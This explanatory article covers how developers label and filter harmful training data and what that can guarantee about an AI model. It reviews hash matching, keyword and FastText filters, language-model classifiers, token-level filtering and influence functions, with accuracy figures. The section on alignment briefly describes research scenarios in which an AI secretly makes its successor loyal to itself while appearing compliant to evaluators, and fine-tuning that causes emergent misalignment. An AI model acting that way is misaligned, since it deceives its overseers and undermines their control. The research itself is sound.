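# Classifying Harmful Training Data, and What It Can Guarantee About an AI Model

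## What training data is labelled for, and what a guarantee would claim

Training data is the text, images and other files from which an AI model learns. Much of it comes from the open web, and some of it is criminal, dangerous or vile. Developers therefore run programs that label each item as harmful or harmless, and they remove, mask or rewrite the items labelled harmful. They hope that a model trained without harmful material will be less likely to do harm. This hope combines two claims, that the data is free of harmful material and that the model is less likely to do harm, and evidence for one is mostly not evidence for the other.

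### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. Nobody labels the passages as true or decent. Training adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the token that came next in the text more probable, whether the passage is a recipe or a threat.

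Common Crawl, a foundation that copies web pages in bulk, collected 2.2 billion pages in its November 2026 crawl. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, pretrained the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. A table in *UberWeb* (2026) lists 36 trillion tokens for the smaller Qwen3 models.

The whole path from web crawl to training corpus is public for one open model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, started with 252.6 billion crawled documents. They blocked known spam and adult sites and dropped pages that were too short, too repetitive or not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates cut that to 9.7 billion. They then added scientific papers, code and other sources, and sampled from the combined pool to get a final mix of 3.87 billion documents and 5.93 trillion tokens. One person spending a minute on each document, without sleeping,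 would need more than 7,000 years, so programs have to do the labelling and people can only check samples.

Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller dataset, to change how the model behaves or what it is good at. A typical item is a request paired with a good answer. The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model was fine-tuned on about 2.25 million of these. Roughly two thirds were mathematics and code, and about 86,000 came from datasets about safety. One person reading without sleep would finish them in a little over four years, so a team could look at them all. Many developers, including DeepSeek, then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of that material does not exist until training is under way, so nobody can label it in advance.

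### Four kinds of harmful data

"Harmful" covers at least four things, and they have little in common apart from the word.

Possessing some files is a crime regardless of how they are used, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the clearest example. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports hundreds of known CSAM images in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. The investigators relied partly on hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. According to 404 Media, they found 3,226 suspected instances, outside checks validated 1,008 of them, and the organisation behind the dataset took it offline.

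Dual-use knowledge is legal and often valuable, but it could also help someone cause serious harm. A paper on the genetics of large viruses can help a vaccine laboratory and, in principle, a person who wants to start an epidemic. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered such text out of pretraining data. They tested what their models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology close to, but short of, weapons work. One sample question is about the difficulty of building a genetic system for viruses such as SARS-CoV-2. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) say it is an open question how finely a filter can separate such material from ordinary science.

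Most people first picture toxic or hateful content, such as a page that urges hatred of an ethnic group or makes suicide look romantic. This content is hard to label because the label depends on intent as well as subject. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages into "safe", "topical" and "toxic", where a topical page discusses a harm and a toxic one promotes it. A policy discussion of drug regulation is topical, for example, while a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic. The paper estimates that toxic pages make up 2.1 to 4.1% of the web datasets it examined and topical pages 3.4 to 10.6%, so a filter that went by subject alone would remove a good deal of journalism and medical writing.

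The last kind is text that shows bad behaviour a model may imitate. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. One example is from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which an AI works out how to make its successor loyal to itself. The passage is legal and contains no insults or dangerous techniques. The worry is that a model trained on many such passages, and then told that it is an AI assistant, will predict that an AI assistant behaves that way. A research paper warning about deceptive AI might have the same effect. Fine-tuning data can contain more ordinary examples of bad behaviour, such as a customer-service transcript in which the agent lies to keep a sale.

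A court can decide whether an image is illegal. Whether a virology paper is dangerous depends on what a reader could do with it, and whether a story about a scheming AI is harmful depends on how training on it changes the model, which nobody can tell from reading the story. "Clean" data is therefore only clean of a particular kind of harm. A developer could remove every slur from a corpus and still leave in a lot of weapons-related biology.

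### How to measure a classifier

A harmfulness classifier is a program that scores how likely a piece of data is to be harmful under a stated definition. It can be as simple as a word list or as complex as another language model. The developer chooses a threshold and treats every item that scores above it as harmful; Chen and colleagues used 0.939 for their filter. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but also discards more harmless ones.

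Suppose a classifier sorts 100 items, 10 of which are truly harmful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Truly harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The usual measures can all be read off this table.

- The base rate is the share of all items that are truly harmful: 10 of 100, or 10%.
- Recall is the share of truly harmful items that the classifier flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
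- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful: 8 of 17, or 47%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags by mistake: 9 of 90, or 10%.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × (0.47 × 0.80) / (0.47 + 0.80), or about 0.59. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both of its ingredients are.

Plain accuracy is a poor guide. This classifier gets 89 of 100 items right, and a program that never flagged anything would get 90.

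Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If recall stays at 80% and the false positive rate at 10%, but only one item in a thousand is harmful, then among 100,000 items the classifier flags 80 of the 100 harmful ones along with 9,990 harmless ones, and precision drops below 1%. Precision would be far lower for CSAM, which is much rarer. LAION's index holds some 5.8 billion images (Fortune, 2023), of which about one in 1.8 million is a suspected instance. The classifier in the table would also flag around 580 million innocent images.

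Real classifiers can do much better than the one in the table. The best one that Mendu and colleagues built from a prompted language model had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79 on toxic pages (F1 0.83). They tested it on 491 pages chosen to include plenty of each kind of harm. In a raw crawl, toxic pages are much rarer, but most harmless pages are also easier to recognise, so the precision there is hard to predict.

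### What "aligned" means, and two ways of being safe

Here, an aligned model is one that acts as its developers and users intend, even when another action would give it more power or keep it from being shut down. Tice and colleagues test this with 4,174 questions, each of which describes a situation and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model has to design its own successor. It can make the successor follow the goals its developers wrote down, or make it loyal to the current model while appearing to evaluators to have complied. The score is the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned action. This measure is well defined but narrow, since choosing an action in a quiz is not the same as taking it.

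Alignment and ignorance are easy to confuse because either can keep a model from giving harmful help. Asked how to make a pathogen more infectious, an ignorant model may try to answer and fail, while an aligned model may know the answer and refuse. Evaluators test knowledge with exam questions and willingness with scenarios and requests. The two protections also fail in different ways. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models lacked dangerous knowledge but could still use it when someone put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. A model that refuses may still have the knowledge, and a cleverly worded request or a little further fine-tuning can get it to help.

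O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is much better at keeping precise scientific knowledge out of a model than at preventing propensities such as rudeness or a readiness to go along with harmful requests. Precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, which can be removed. The propensities require no precise knowledge, and a model might learn them from almost any text. Their hypothesis looks a little too strong as a general rule. When Tice and colleagues filtered out most discussion of AI, the share of misaligned choices on their main set of questions fell from 45% to 31%, so removing data can shift a propensity, although it did not come close to eliminating this one.

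### The four claims inside a guarantee

A guarantee, as opposed to a reassurance, is a claim about a model's behaviour that states its conditions and its margin of error and that someone can check. An example would be: "Without search tools, and before any further fine-tuning, this model scores within two percentage points of guessing on a stated set of questions about weapons-related biology." "We trained it on clean data" says nothing about behaviour at all. There is commercial demand for something stronger; Apart, a research organisation, sees in *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it* "strong commercial interests to provide guarantees for aligned outcomes", and it lists harmfulness classification among the means. To get from labels on data to a guarantee about a model, a developer has to establish four things:

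1. The labels match the definition of harm.
2. Little harmful data remains after filtering.
3. A model trained on the rest behaves as intended.
4. An outsider can confirm that this data, and no other, trained the model.

Comparing labels with human judgement tests whether they match the definition, but the definition itself limits how closely they can match. Mendu and colleagues had two experts, each with more than five years' experience, label their test pages independently. The experts' agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. That is good, but a classifier cannot agree perfectly with both of them. O'Brien and colleagues note that attempts to define what counts as harmful usually leave grey areas that people can exploit. They avoided this problem by using performance on an existing benchmark as their target.

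Even with good labels, finding out how much harmful data remains requires an audit of the finished dataset. For example, if 3% of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's were toxic and a filter had a recall of 80%, about 23 million toxic documents would remain, or around 0.6% of the corpus. (These figures are illustrative, not measurements of Olmo 3.) An audit cannot determine whether that is little enough, because the answer depends on what a model learns from those documents.

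Only training a model, or a theory that predicts the result of training, can show how filtering the data changes the model. In the cleanest experiments, researchers train two models from scratch that differ only in whether the data was filtered, and then compare them. Each run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, for models far smaller than the leading ones. The results can also contradict tests of the classifier. One classifier used by Chen and colleagues had the highest F1 of those they scored, 0.96, on test documents written by a language model. When they added it as a second step in their actual filter, the trained model did slightly better on weapons-related questions than one trained with no filter. They suggest that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

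The remaining claim is about trust between parties, and the evidence for it comes from cryptography, repeating parts of the training, and disclosure. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) define a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) has a similar aim for the later fine-tuning stage and proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the verifier without revealing the underlying data.

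It is hard to show that a model was trained on the approved data and no other. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that a developer could train first on a private scrape and then on the approved data. It proposes that the developer give a verifier snapshots of the model from throughout training, with a record of the data used between them, so that the verifier can rerun the steps and check whether the results match. Companies may not want to share the snapshots and records. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that the protocol from Choi and colleagues does not apply where the data is not fully known before training, as in reinforcement learning. It leaves for future research the problem of showing that a given dataset was not used.

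In practice, outsiders mostly depend on what developers choose to publish. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 language model releases whose weights are public. Developers adequately stated the size of the pretraining data for 37 releases and stated which subject areas it came from for three. No release met the criterion for giving outsiders access to the data. Verification is expensive even for the most open projects. Anyone can download the data for Olmo 3, but confirming that it produced the 32-billion-parameter model would mean repeating a process that took Ettinger and colleagues about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips and, by their estimate, cost $2.75 million.

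## How harmful text and images are labelled

A developer with hundreds of millions of documents to label can spend very little on each. Labelling methods differ in cost by many orders of magnitude, and the cheaper ones cost less because they ignore most of what a human reader would look at. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists cost, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality as reasons why large training sets are hard to filter. Reducing one of these problems usually makes another worse.

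### Hash matching

In hash matching, a program looks up a file's fingerprint, a short string called a hash, in a database. People have already judged every file whose hash is in the database, so the program only reports whether there is a match.

Cryptographic hashes such as MD5 and SHA-256 match only when two files are identical. Cropping an image or saving it at a lower quality changes its hash completely, so a program that compares hashes misses it. Perceptual hashes depend on how an image looks to a person. Similar images get similar hashes, and the program treats two hashes as a match if they are close enough. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*, a guide to child safety measures for online platforms, lists PhotoDNA, PDQ and pHash as examples. PhotoDNA, developed by Microsoft, is among the most widely used for detecting CSAM, according to *Robustness and Collision-Resistance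 of PhotoDNA*.

"Close enough" lets in some errors. As Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* explains, the method compares images and not what they depict, so very similar pictures of different things can match, while very different pictures of the same thing will not. (Ofcom is the UK's communications regulator.)

A bigger limitation is that hash matching finds only known material. Companies therefore add classifiers and behavioural signals to catch new abuse, as the Tech Coalition's *Understanding CSAM detection* describes. According to OpenAI's *combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*, the company matches hashes against material flagged by its own child safety team or vetted by Thorn, a child-protection organisation, and runs Thorn's classifier on user uploads to look for images nobody has catalogued yet. Most developers could not easily train such a classifier themselves,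 since the training examples are illegal to possess.

Hashes are much less useful for dangerous text than for illegal images. The harm in an illegal image lies in the particular file, but anyone can reword a laboratory protocol without making it less dangerous.

### Word lists and word counts

The simplest text filter is a list of forbidden terms. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited two such lists on sentences from Common Crawl. One contains slurs. The other contains sexual vocabulary, and developers used it to build the well-known web corpus C4. Each list flags any sentence that contains one of its terms, whatever the rest of the sentence is about.

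The choice of terms strongly affects which sentences a list flags. Among sentences that at least one of the audited filters had flagged, the sexual-vocabulary list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The slur list flagged a larger share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people, because its compilers had not included vocabulary associated with transgender people.

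Chen and colleagues used a slightly less crude method. They compiled a list of names connected with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and scored each document by how densely those names occurred in it. A short page about mustard gas would therefore score higher than a long history of the First World War that mentions it once. The method still misses a procedure that doesn't include the substance's name. Chen and colleagues left the method out of their F1 comparison because they had designed it to catch only some of the harmful material.

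FastText, a fast text classifier, replaces the hand-written list with weights learned from labelled examples. Chen and colleagues used a version that looks at single words and pairs of adjacent words. Each word or pair has a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. The program averages the vectors and turns the result into a probability:

$$p(\text{harmful}\mid x)=\sigma\left(w\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i+b\right)$$

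Here $v_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th word or pair in document $x$, $w$ and $b$ are further learned numbers, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Words can now lower the harm score as well as raise it, and nobody has to think of them in advance. But averaging discards all word order beyond adjacent pairs. A warning never to mix two household cleaners and an instruction to mix them share most of their words and pairs, so they get similar scores.

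FastText takes orders of magnitude less compute than even a small language model, which makes it appealing for web-scale data. The published recipe for Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, includes a FastText toxicity classifier trained on Jigsaw, a collection of labelled online comments.

### Small language models and written policies

A language model can in principle tell a warning from an instruction, because its internal representation of each word depends on the words around it. Developers make a classifier by taking a small model, adding an output layer that produces a score, and fine-tuning the model on labelled documents. Chen and colleagues scanned their whole pretraining corpus with such a classifier.

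*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used a similar classifier to grade a pool of 1.15 trillion tokens from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), and treated grades of 3 and above as harmful. An audit found that 61% of the documents graded as severe were benign. Typical false positives were web domain ownership records, search-engine spam, source code, and safety data sheets, which mention poisons and injuries in order to prevent harm. These mistakes suggest that the classifier still relied heavily on vocabulary and format.

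Small models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so O'Brien and colleagues split long documents into chunks and flagged a whole document if any of its chunks scored above the threshold. Longer documents therefore had more chances to be flagged.

Developers can also set the threshold by how much data to remove, instead of using a fixed score. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ranked documents by medical content and removed the highest-scoring ones until they had cut 20% of the corpus's tokens. This fixes in advance how much data the developer loses, but not how much unwanted text is left.

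Developers using a large model can write a policy instead of supplying labelled examples. The model is given the policy and a document, and it classifies the document. Developers can then change the definition of harm by editing the prompt, without retraining the model. For example, O'Brien and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights), to classify borderline documents as dangerous and to lean toward that label for technical text about COVID.

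A written policy may be a poor substitute for labelled examples. Chen and colleagues' prompted classifier did badly as a filter on real documents, and one explanation they offered was that harm is nuanced in ways that are easier to learn from labelled data than to specify in a prompt. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* similarly reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still do better than its models, which are built to apply a policy that the user supplies.

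The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. O'Brien and colleagues use the rule of thumb that processing text takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Labelling their 500 billion pretraining tokens with Llama 3.3 70B would therefore have taken about 7 × 10²² operations, more than twice the 3.14 × 10²² used to train their own 6.9-billion-parameter model.

### Holdout loss

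Chen and colleagues also tried a method that needs no definition of harm, only examples of it. They adapted it from work by Mindermann and colleagues in 2022. It relies on the loss, the quantity that pretraining reduces, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict. For a document $x$ with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the loss under a model $\theta$ is

$$L_\theta(x)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

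The researchers built a "canary model" specialised in harmful weapons text and compared it with an ordinary base model. They described the comparison in words; as a formula, the score is

$$s(x)=L_{\text{base}}(x)-L_{\text{canary}}(x),$$

and the developer flags the document if $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold. Suppose a page has a loss of 2.8 under the base model and 2.3 under the canary. The score is 0.5, which means that the canary gives each token about 1.65 times as much probability on (geometric) average. A nursery rhyme might have a loss of 0.4 under both models and so a score of zero. Without the subtraction, the rhyme would look like the more suspicious of the two, simply because it is easy to predict.

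To make the canary, they either fine-tuned a base model on harmful documents or put such documents in the prompt of a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse requests. Both versions used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was one of Anthropic's larger models at the time. The method therefore takes a lot of compute, because every document has to go through two large models. The score also rises when a document resembles the harmful examples in ways unrelated to harm. If most of those examples were journal articles, the canary would become better at predicting journal articles, and harmless ones would score too high. A fine-tuned canary is also a model specialised in weapons, so its developer has to keep it secure.

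### Where the labels come from

All of the learned methods depend on examples that somebody has already labelled. People can supply these labels, but they are slow and they disagree. Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students judge 500 sentences. The students said whether they would remove the document and what harm might follow from keeping or removing it, rather than whether the sentence was toxic. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but their agreement was only 0.46 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. These figures imply that two people answering at random, with the same overall preference for keeping documents, would have agreed about 72% of the time.

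O'Brien and colleagues avoided much of this work by using papers that experts had already sorted. The WMDP benchmark team had published one set of 24,453 papers with knowledge related to biological threats and another of 66,360 on general biology. But almost all of the labelled documents were scientific papers, and the web also contains lecture transcripts, news reports and exam questions on the same subjects. A classifier trained only on papers might miss these.

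So the researchers had a small language model rewrite every threat-related paper as a lecture, an exam and an article. They kept all versions of a paper on the same side of the split between training and test data, since otherwise the test would have rewarded the classifier for recognising papers it had already seen. They also had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 real web documents. This is distillation: an expensive model labels a sample, and a cheap model learns to reproduce its labels on everything else. The resulting training set looked like this:

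| Source of the example | Related to biothreats | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Documents curated by experts | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Rewritten versions | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web documents labelled by Llama 3.3 70B | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

Fewer than a quarter of the threat-related examples were original texts chosen by experts. A language model supplied the wording or the label for the rest, and a classifier distilled from another model tends to repeat that model's mistakes.

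Chen and colleagues relied on synthetic text even more heavily for testing, because they had no labelled documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions, and a helpful-only version of the model wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. Both kinds of document are answers to exam questions, unlike most web pages.

Every label records the judgement of one particular labeller. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, notes that its "0% unsafe" pool of images contains no unsafe content only according to the labeller that built it.

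### A two-stage filter: Deep Ignorance

Developers can combine a method that takes very little compute with one that takes a moderate amount, as the filter in *Deep Ignorance* does. O'Brien and colleagues had 409,935,485 pretraining documents to check for biothreat-related knowledge.

The researchers first built a blocklist. They ran Llama 3.3 70B on the 15,231 expert-curated papers in the training set to extract scientific keywords that rarely appear in ordinary text, then used it again to assess whether each keyword was relevant to biological risk on its own. They kept a keyword only if threat-related papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the biology papers, which left 6,178 keywords. Some are quite specific, such as "filoviruses" (the family that includes Ebola), but a random sample they published also includes the broader terms "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells".

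Filtering then takes two steps:

1. A program looks for blocklist terms in every document. A document with fewer than two stays in the corpus, and nothing else examines it. This settled the matter for 91.58% of the pretraining documents, using only ordinary processors.
2. The remaining 8.42%, about 34.5 million documents, go to ModernBERT-Large, a language model with 395 million parameters that the researchers had fine-tuned on the examples in the table. It scores each chunk, and the filter removes the document if any chunk exceeds the threshold.

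The first step needs high recall, because documents the blocklist misses never reach the classifier. Its precision can be low, because the classifier can restore harmless documents that the blocklist flags. The two-hit rule makes sense given these requirements, but it counts terms without adjusting for length, so a long document can reach two hits more easily than a short one.

The researchers also set the classifier's threshold low, at 0.0105, so a score of barely more than 1% was enough to remove a document. In the final stage of pretraining, which used higher-quality data, the filter removed a news item about oil prices during the pandemic and an encyclopaedia article about a college basketball tournament that COVID had cut short. It also removed a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering, which is harder to explain. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter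 removed 2.02% of the documents at that stage, compared with 4.96% at 0.0105. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much, and they thought that more precise filters were well within reach.

Building and running the filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of what it took to train the model. About half of that went to writing synthetic documents and another 17% to Llama's labels. Running the classifier accounted for less than a third. Without the blocklist, ModernBERT would have had to process all 500 billion pretraining tokens, which would have taken roughly 4 × 10²⁰ operations, more than the entire two-stage filter took. Since a developer has to write the synthetic documents and collect the labels only once, filtering should take a smaller percentage of training compute for a larger model.

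The researchers also tried a "strong" filter, which stopped after the first step and discarded every document with two hits. It removed the full 8.42%.

### Labelling single tokens

Each of these filters gives one label to a whole document, but documents often contain both harmful and harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, labelled individual tokens instead. They wanted a model that knew little medicine but plenty of biology, as a harmless stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge. They were partly motivated by an old observation that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had learned some French from occasional phrases quoted in its English training documents.

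Nobody has a large supply of text with every token labelled as medical or not. To make one, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into a few active features, called latents, out of many thousands. It is often possible to describe in words what makes a latent active. They took an existing autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and proceeded as follows:

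1. One language model wrote a description of each latent, and another judged whether the description was medical. After discarding latents with unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600 medical ones.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of those latents were unusually active on it, at four or more standard deviations above their mean.
3. They extended the label to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical latent was active at all, and repeated this until nothing changed.

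Requiring two latents guards against very general ones, such as the latent for "references to health and medical information", which also responds to a good deal of biochemistry that the researchers wanted to keep. The third step captures whole phrases. In "insert the catheter", only "catheter" is medical by itself, but the whole phrase forms the instruction.

Running a 9-billion-parameter model and its autoencoder over the entire corpus would have taken far too much compute. Rathi and Radford instead used 8.2 million labelled tokens, half of them medical, to train a small probe, which is a simple linear classifier on top of another model's internal representations. The representations came from two small language models joined together, one processing text from left to right and the other from right to left. The right-to-left model matters because the words that show whether "virus" is a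 medical or a computer security term may come after it.

Developers can handle a flagged token in two ways during pretraining. Loss masking leaves the token in the context but does not train the model to predict it. Removal applies the same mask and also replaces the token with a neutral placeholder, so the model never receives it as input.

Labelling individual tokens can be more precise than labelling whole documents. About 77% of documents in the corpus contained at least one medical token. The researchers' document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and about half of the tokens in those were not medical. Filtering whole documents would have removed a lot of harmless text and still left medical passages scattered through the rest. For example, one document about hydroponic farming mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing. A token filter can remove a few words from it instead of keeping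 or discarding the whole document.

Training on a weak classifier's labels also seems to work better with token labels than with document labels. Rathi and Radford trained a deliberately weak classifier and then trained a stronger one on its output. The stronger classifier did better than the weak one at the level of tokens but worse at the level of documents. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. This is encouraging for subjects where no good autoencoder exists.

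A finer label still doesn't settle what should count as medical. The researchers drew the line mostly according to the topics in medical exam benchmarks, which put virology on one side and epidemiology on the other. They also acknowledge that the classifier finds text containing medical knowledge, while the aim is to find text that makes the model better at medicine, and a passage can do that without looking medical. Glarou and Jaggi make the same criticism of refined filters in general, which they say are still a proxy for what the model will learn.

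### Labelling by effect

The direct way to find out how a training example affects a model is to retrain the model without it. Testing thousands of examples this way would take thousands of training runs, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes as typically infeasible. Methods that estimate the effect instead are called data attribution. The classical method is influence functions, which come from statistics.

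Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained weights, $\ell(z,\hat\theta)$ the loss on a training example $z$, and $\phi(\theta)$ a number that measures some behaviour, such as how readily the model gives harmful advice. Now give $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ in training. If training had reached a minimum of the total loss, the slope there was zero, and the weights must shift by some $\Delta\theta$ to make it zero again:

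$$H\,\Delta\theta+\varepsilon\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\hat\theta)\approx 0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\theta\approx-\varepsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the total loss curves around the minimum. Combining this shift with the slope of the behaviour gives the influence of the example:

$$I(z,\phi)=-\nabla_\theta\phi(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

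A positive value means that more weight on $z$ produces more of the behaviour. The developer ranks the examples by this value and removes the highest-ranked ones. For a model with 7 billion weights, the full matrix $H$ would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers approximate it, or leave it out and compare the two gradients directly.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used these scores to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They sampled its answers to 44 unrelated questions, had another model grade them, and used the grades to build $\phi$. About 45% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples and retraining barely changed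 that share. Removing the 20% with the most influence lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the least influence raised it to almost 55%.

Removing the examples that a content classifier, WildGuard, rated as most harmful made no significant difference. All of the advice was bad, which may have made WildGuard's task impossible, so the researchers repeated the test with a mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard told the two apart almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.9171 for the influence scores. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one.) Even so, filtering by influence worked at least as well as filtering by WildGuard's ratings.

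Influence scores are a less convenient property to certify. The models that Paulo and colleagues tested identified broadly the same examples as harmful, but the most influential examples differed between model families and sizes, and the scores worked best on the model that had produced them. Low scores also did not mean that examples were harmless, because models trained only on the least influential examples still became misaligned.

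It is also unclear what the scores measure, because the examples ranked as most influential on a particular test answer often just share its words. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the test answer with a direction $v$ in the model's internal activations that represents a trait such as "evil". It also shows that this method can be roughly approximated by two scores that need much less computation. The first is $v\cdot[a(x,y)-a(x,y')]$, where $a$ stands for the model's activations, $y$ is the training answer to prompt $x$, and $y'$ is the answer the model would have given anyway. The second, $v\cdot a(x,y)$, avoids generating $y'$ but can give a high score to an example that would teach the model nothing new.

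*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the actual effect of removing or reweighting the data. The way to check an estimate is to retrain the model, as Paulo and colleagues did.

Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 examples. Ordinary influence functions took 1,161 seconds, and the fastest approximation took 57. Scoring the 2.25 million fine-tuning examples for the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model would therefore take about 30 days with ordinary influence functions or 36 hours with the approximation, which is practical. Scoring the 410 million documents in *Deep Ignorance* on the same hardware would take about 15 years with the first method or 9 months with the second. More machines would shorten that, but the scores also require a trained model. A developer who wanted to filter pretraining data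 this way would have to train one model on the unfiltered data before filtering the data for the next.

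## Tests of classifier accuracy

Researchers can check a content label by asking people to read the document and say whether they agree with the label, whereas checking an influence score requires retraining a model. Most published accuracy figures come from comparing labels with human judgments in this way. The figures depend heavily on which documents the researchers chose and who supplied the right answers, so they mean little unless the reader knows how the test was designed.

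### Web pages: the Microsoft study

Mendu and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, gave each web page a separate verdict (safe, topical or toxic) on five kinds of harm. To build a test set, they took a million random pages from Common Crawl and prompted GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI model, to pick out every page with even a remote connection to one of the harms. That left about 50,000. They drew a sample spread across topics, added some unrelated pages, and had their two experts label the resulting 491. The classifier under test was a second, more careful prompt for the same model, with guidelines and worked examples. These are its scores on toxic pages:

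| Harm | Toxic pages in the test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 43 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Ideological harm | 50 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Sexual content | 41 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 21 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 12 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Any of these | | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The bottom row has better scores than most of the others, probably because a toxic page still counts as caught when the classifier assigns it to the wrong harm. The row for self-inflicted harm is based on 12 pages, so one page changes its recall by about eight percentage points. The classifier recognises pornography easily but has more difficulty with hate. Mendu and colleagues attribute this difficulty to "reporting" pages, which repeat someone's hateful statement without endorsing it.

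The recall figures are probably a little too high. Toxic pages that GPT-4 Omni missed in the first step had almost no chance of entering the test set, and the same model was then tested on that set. The researchers also repeatedly refined the prompt to improve its score on the same pages.

The classifier's accuracy depends on both the prompt and the model. With the same prompt, Gemini 2 Flash found 55% of the toxic pages, Gemma 2 27B found 23%, and a 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek's R1 found 3%. Mendu and colleagues had expected other models to do worse because they had tuned the prompt for GPT-4 Omni. A developer who switches to a newer model would have to run the test again. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, had a precision of 0.80 on these pages but found only about half of the toxic ones.

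To cover a whole corpus, the researchers distilled the classifier into HarmFormer, a model with 149 million parameters. They labeled three million pages with the original classifier and trained HarmFormer on roughly a quarter of a million of them. On 14,000 held-out pages, HarmFormer had an F1 of 0.85. This score measures agreement with the original classifier's labels, so it isn't comparable to that classifier's own F1 of 0.83. If the original classifier finds 79% of toxic pages and HarmFormer finds 81% of those, HarmFormer finds 64% of the total, plus any it catches that the original missed. Its agreement with the original was weak on hate and violence, with an F1 of 0.51.

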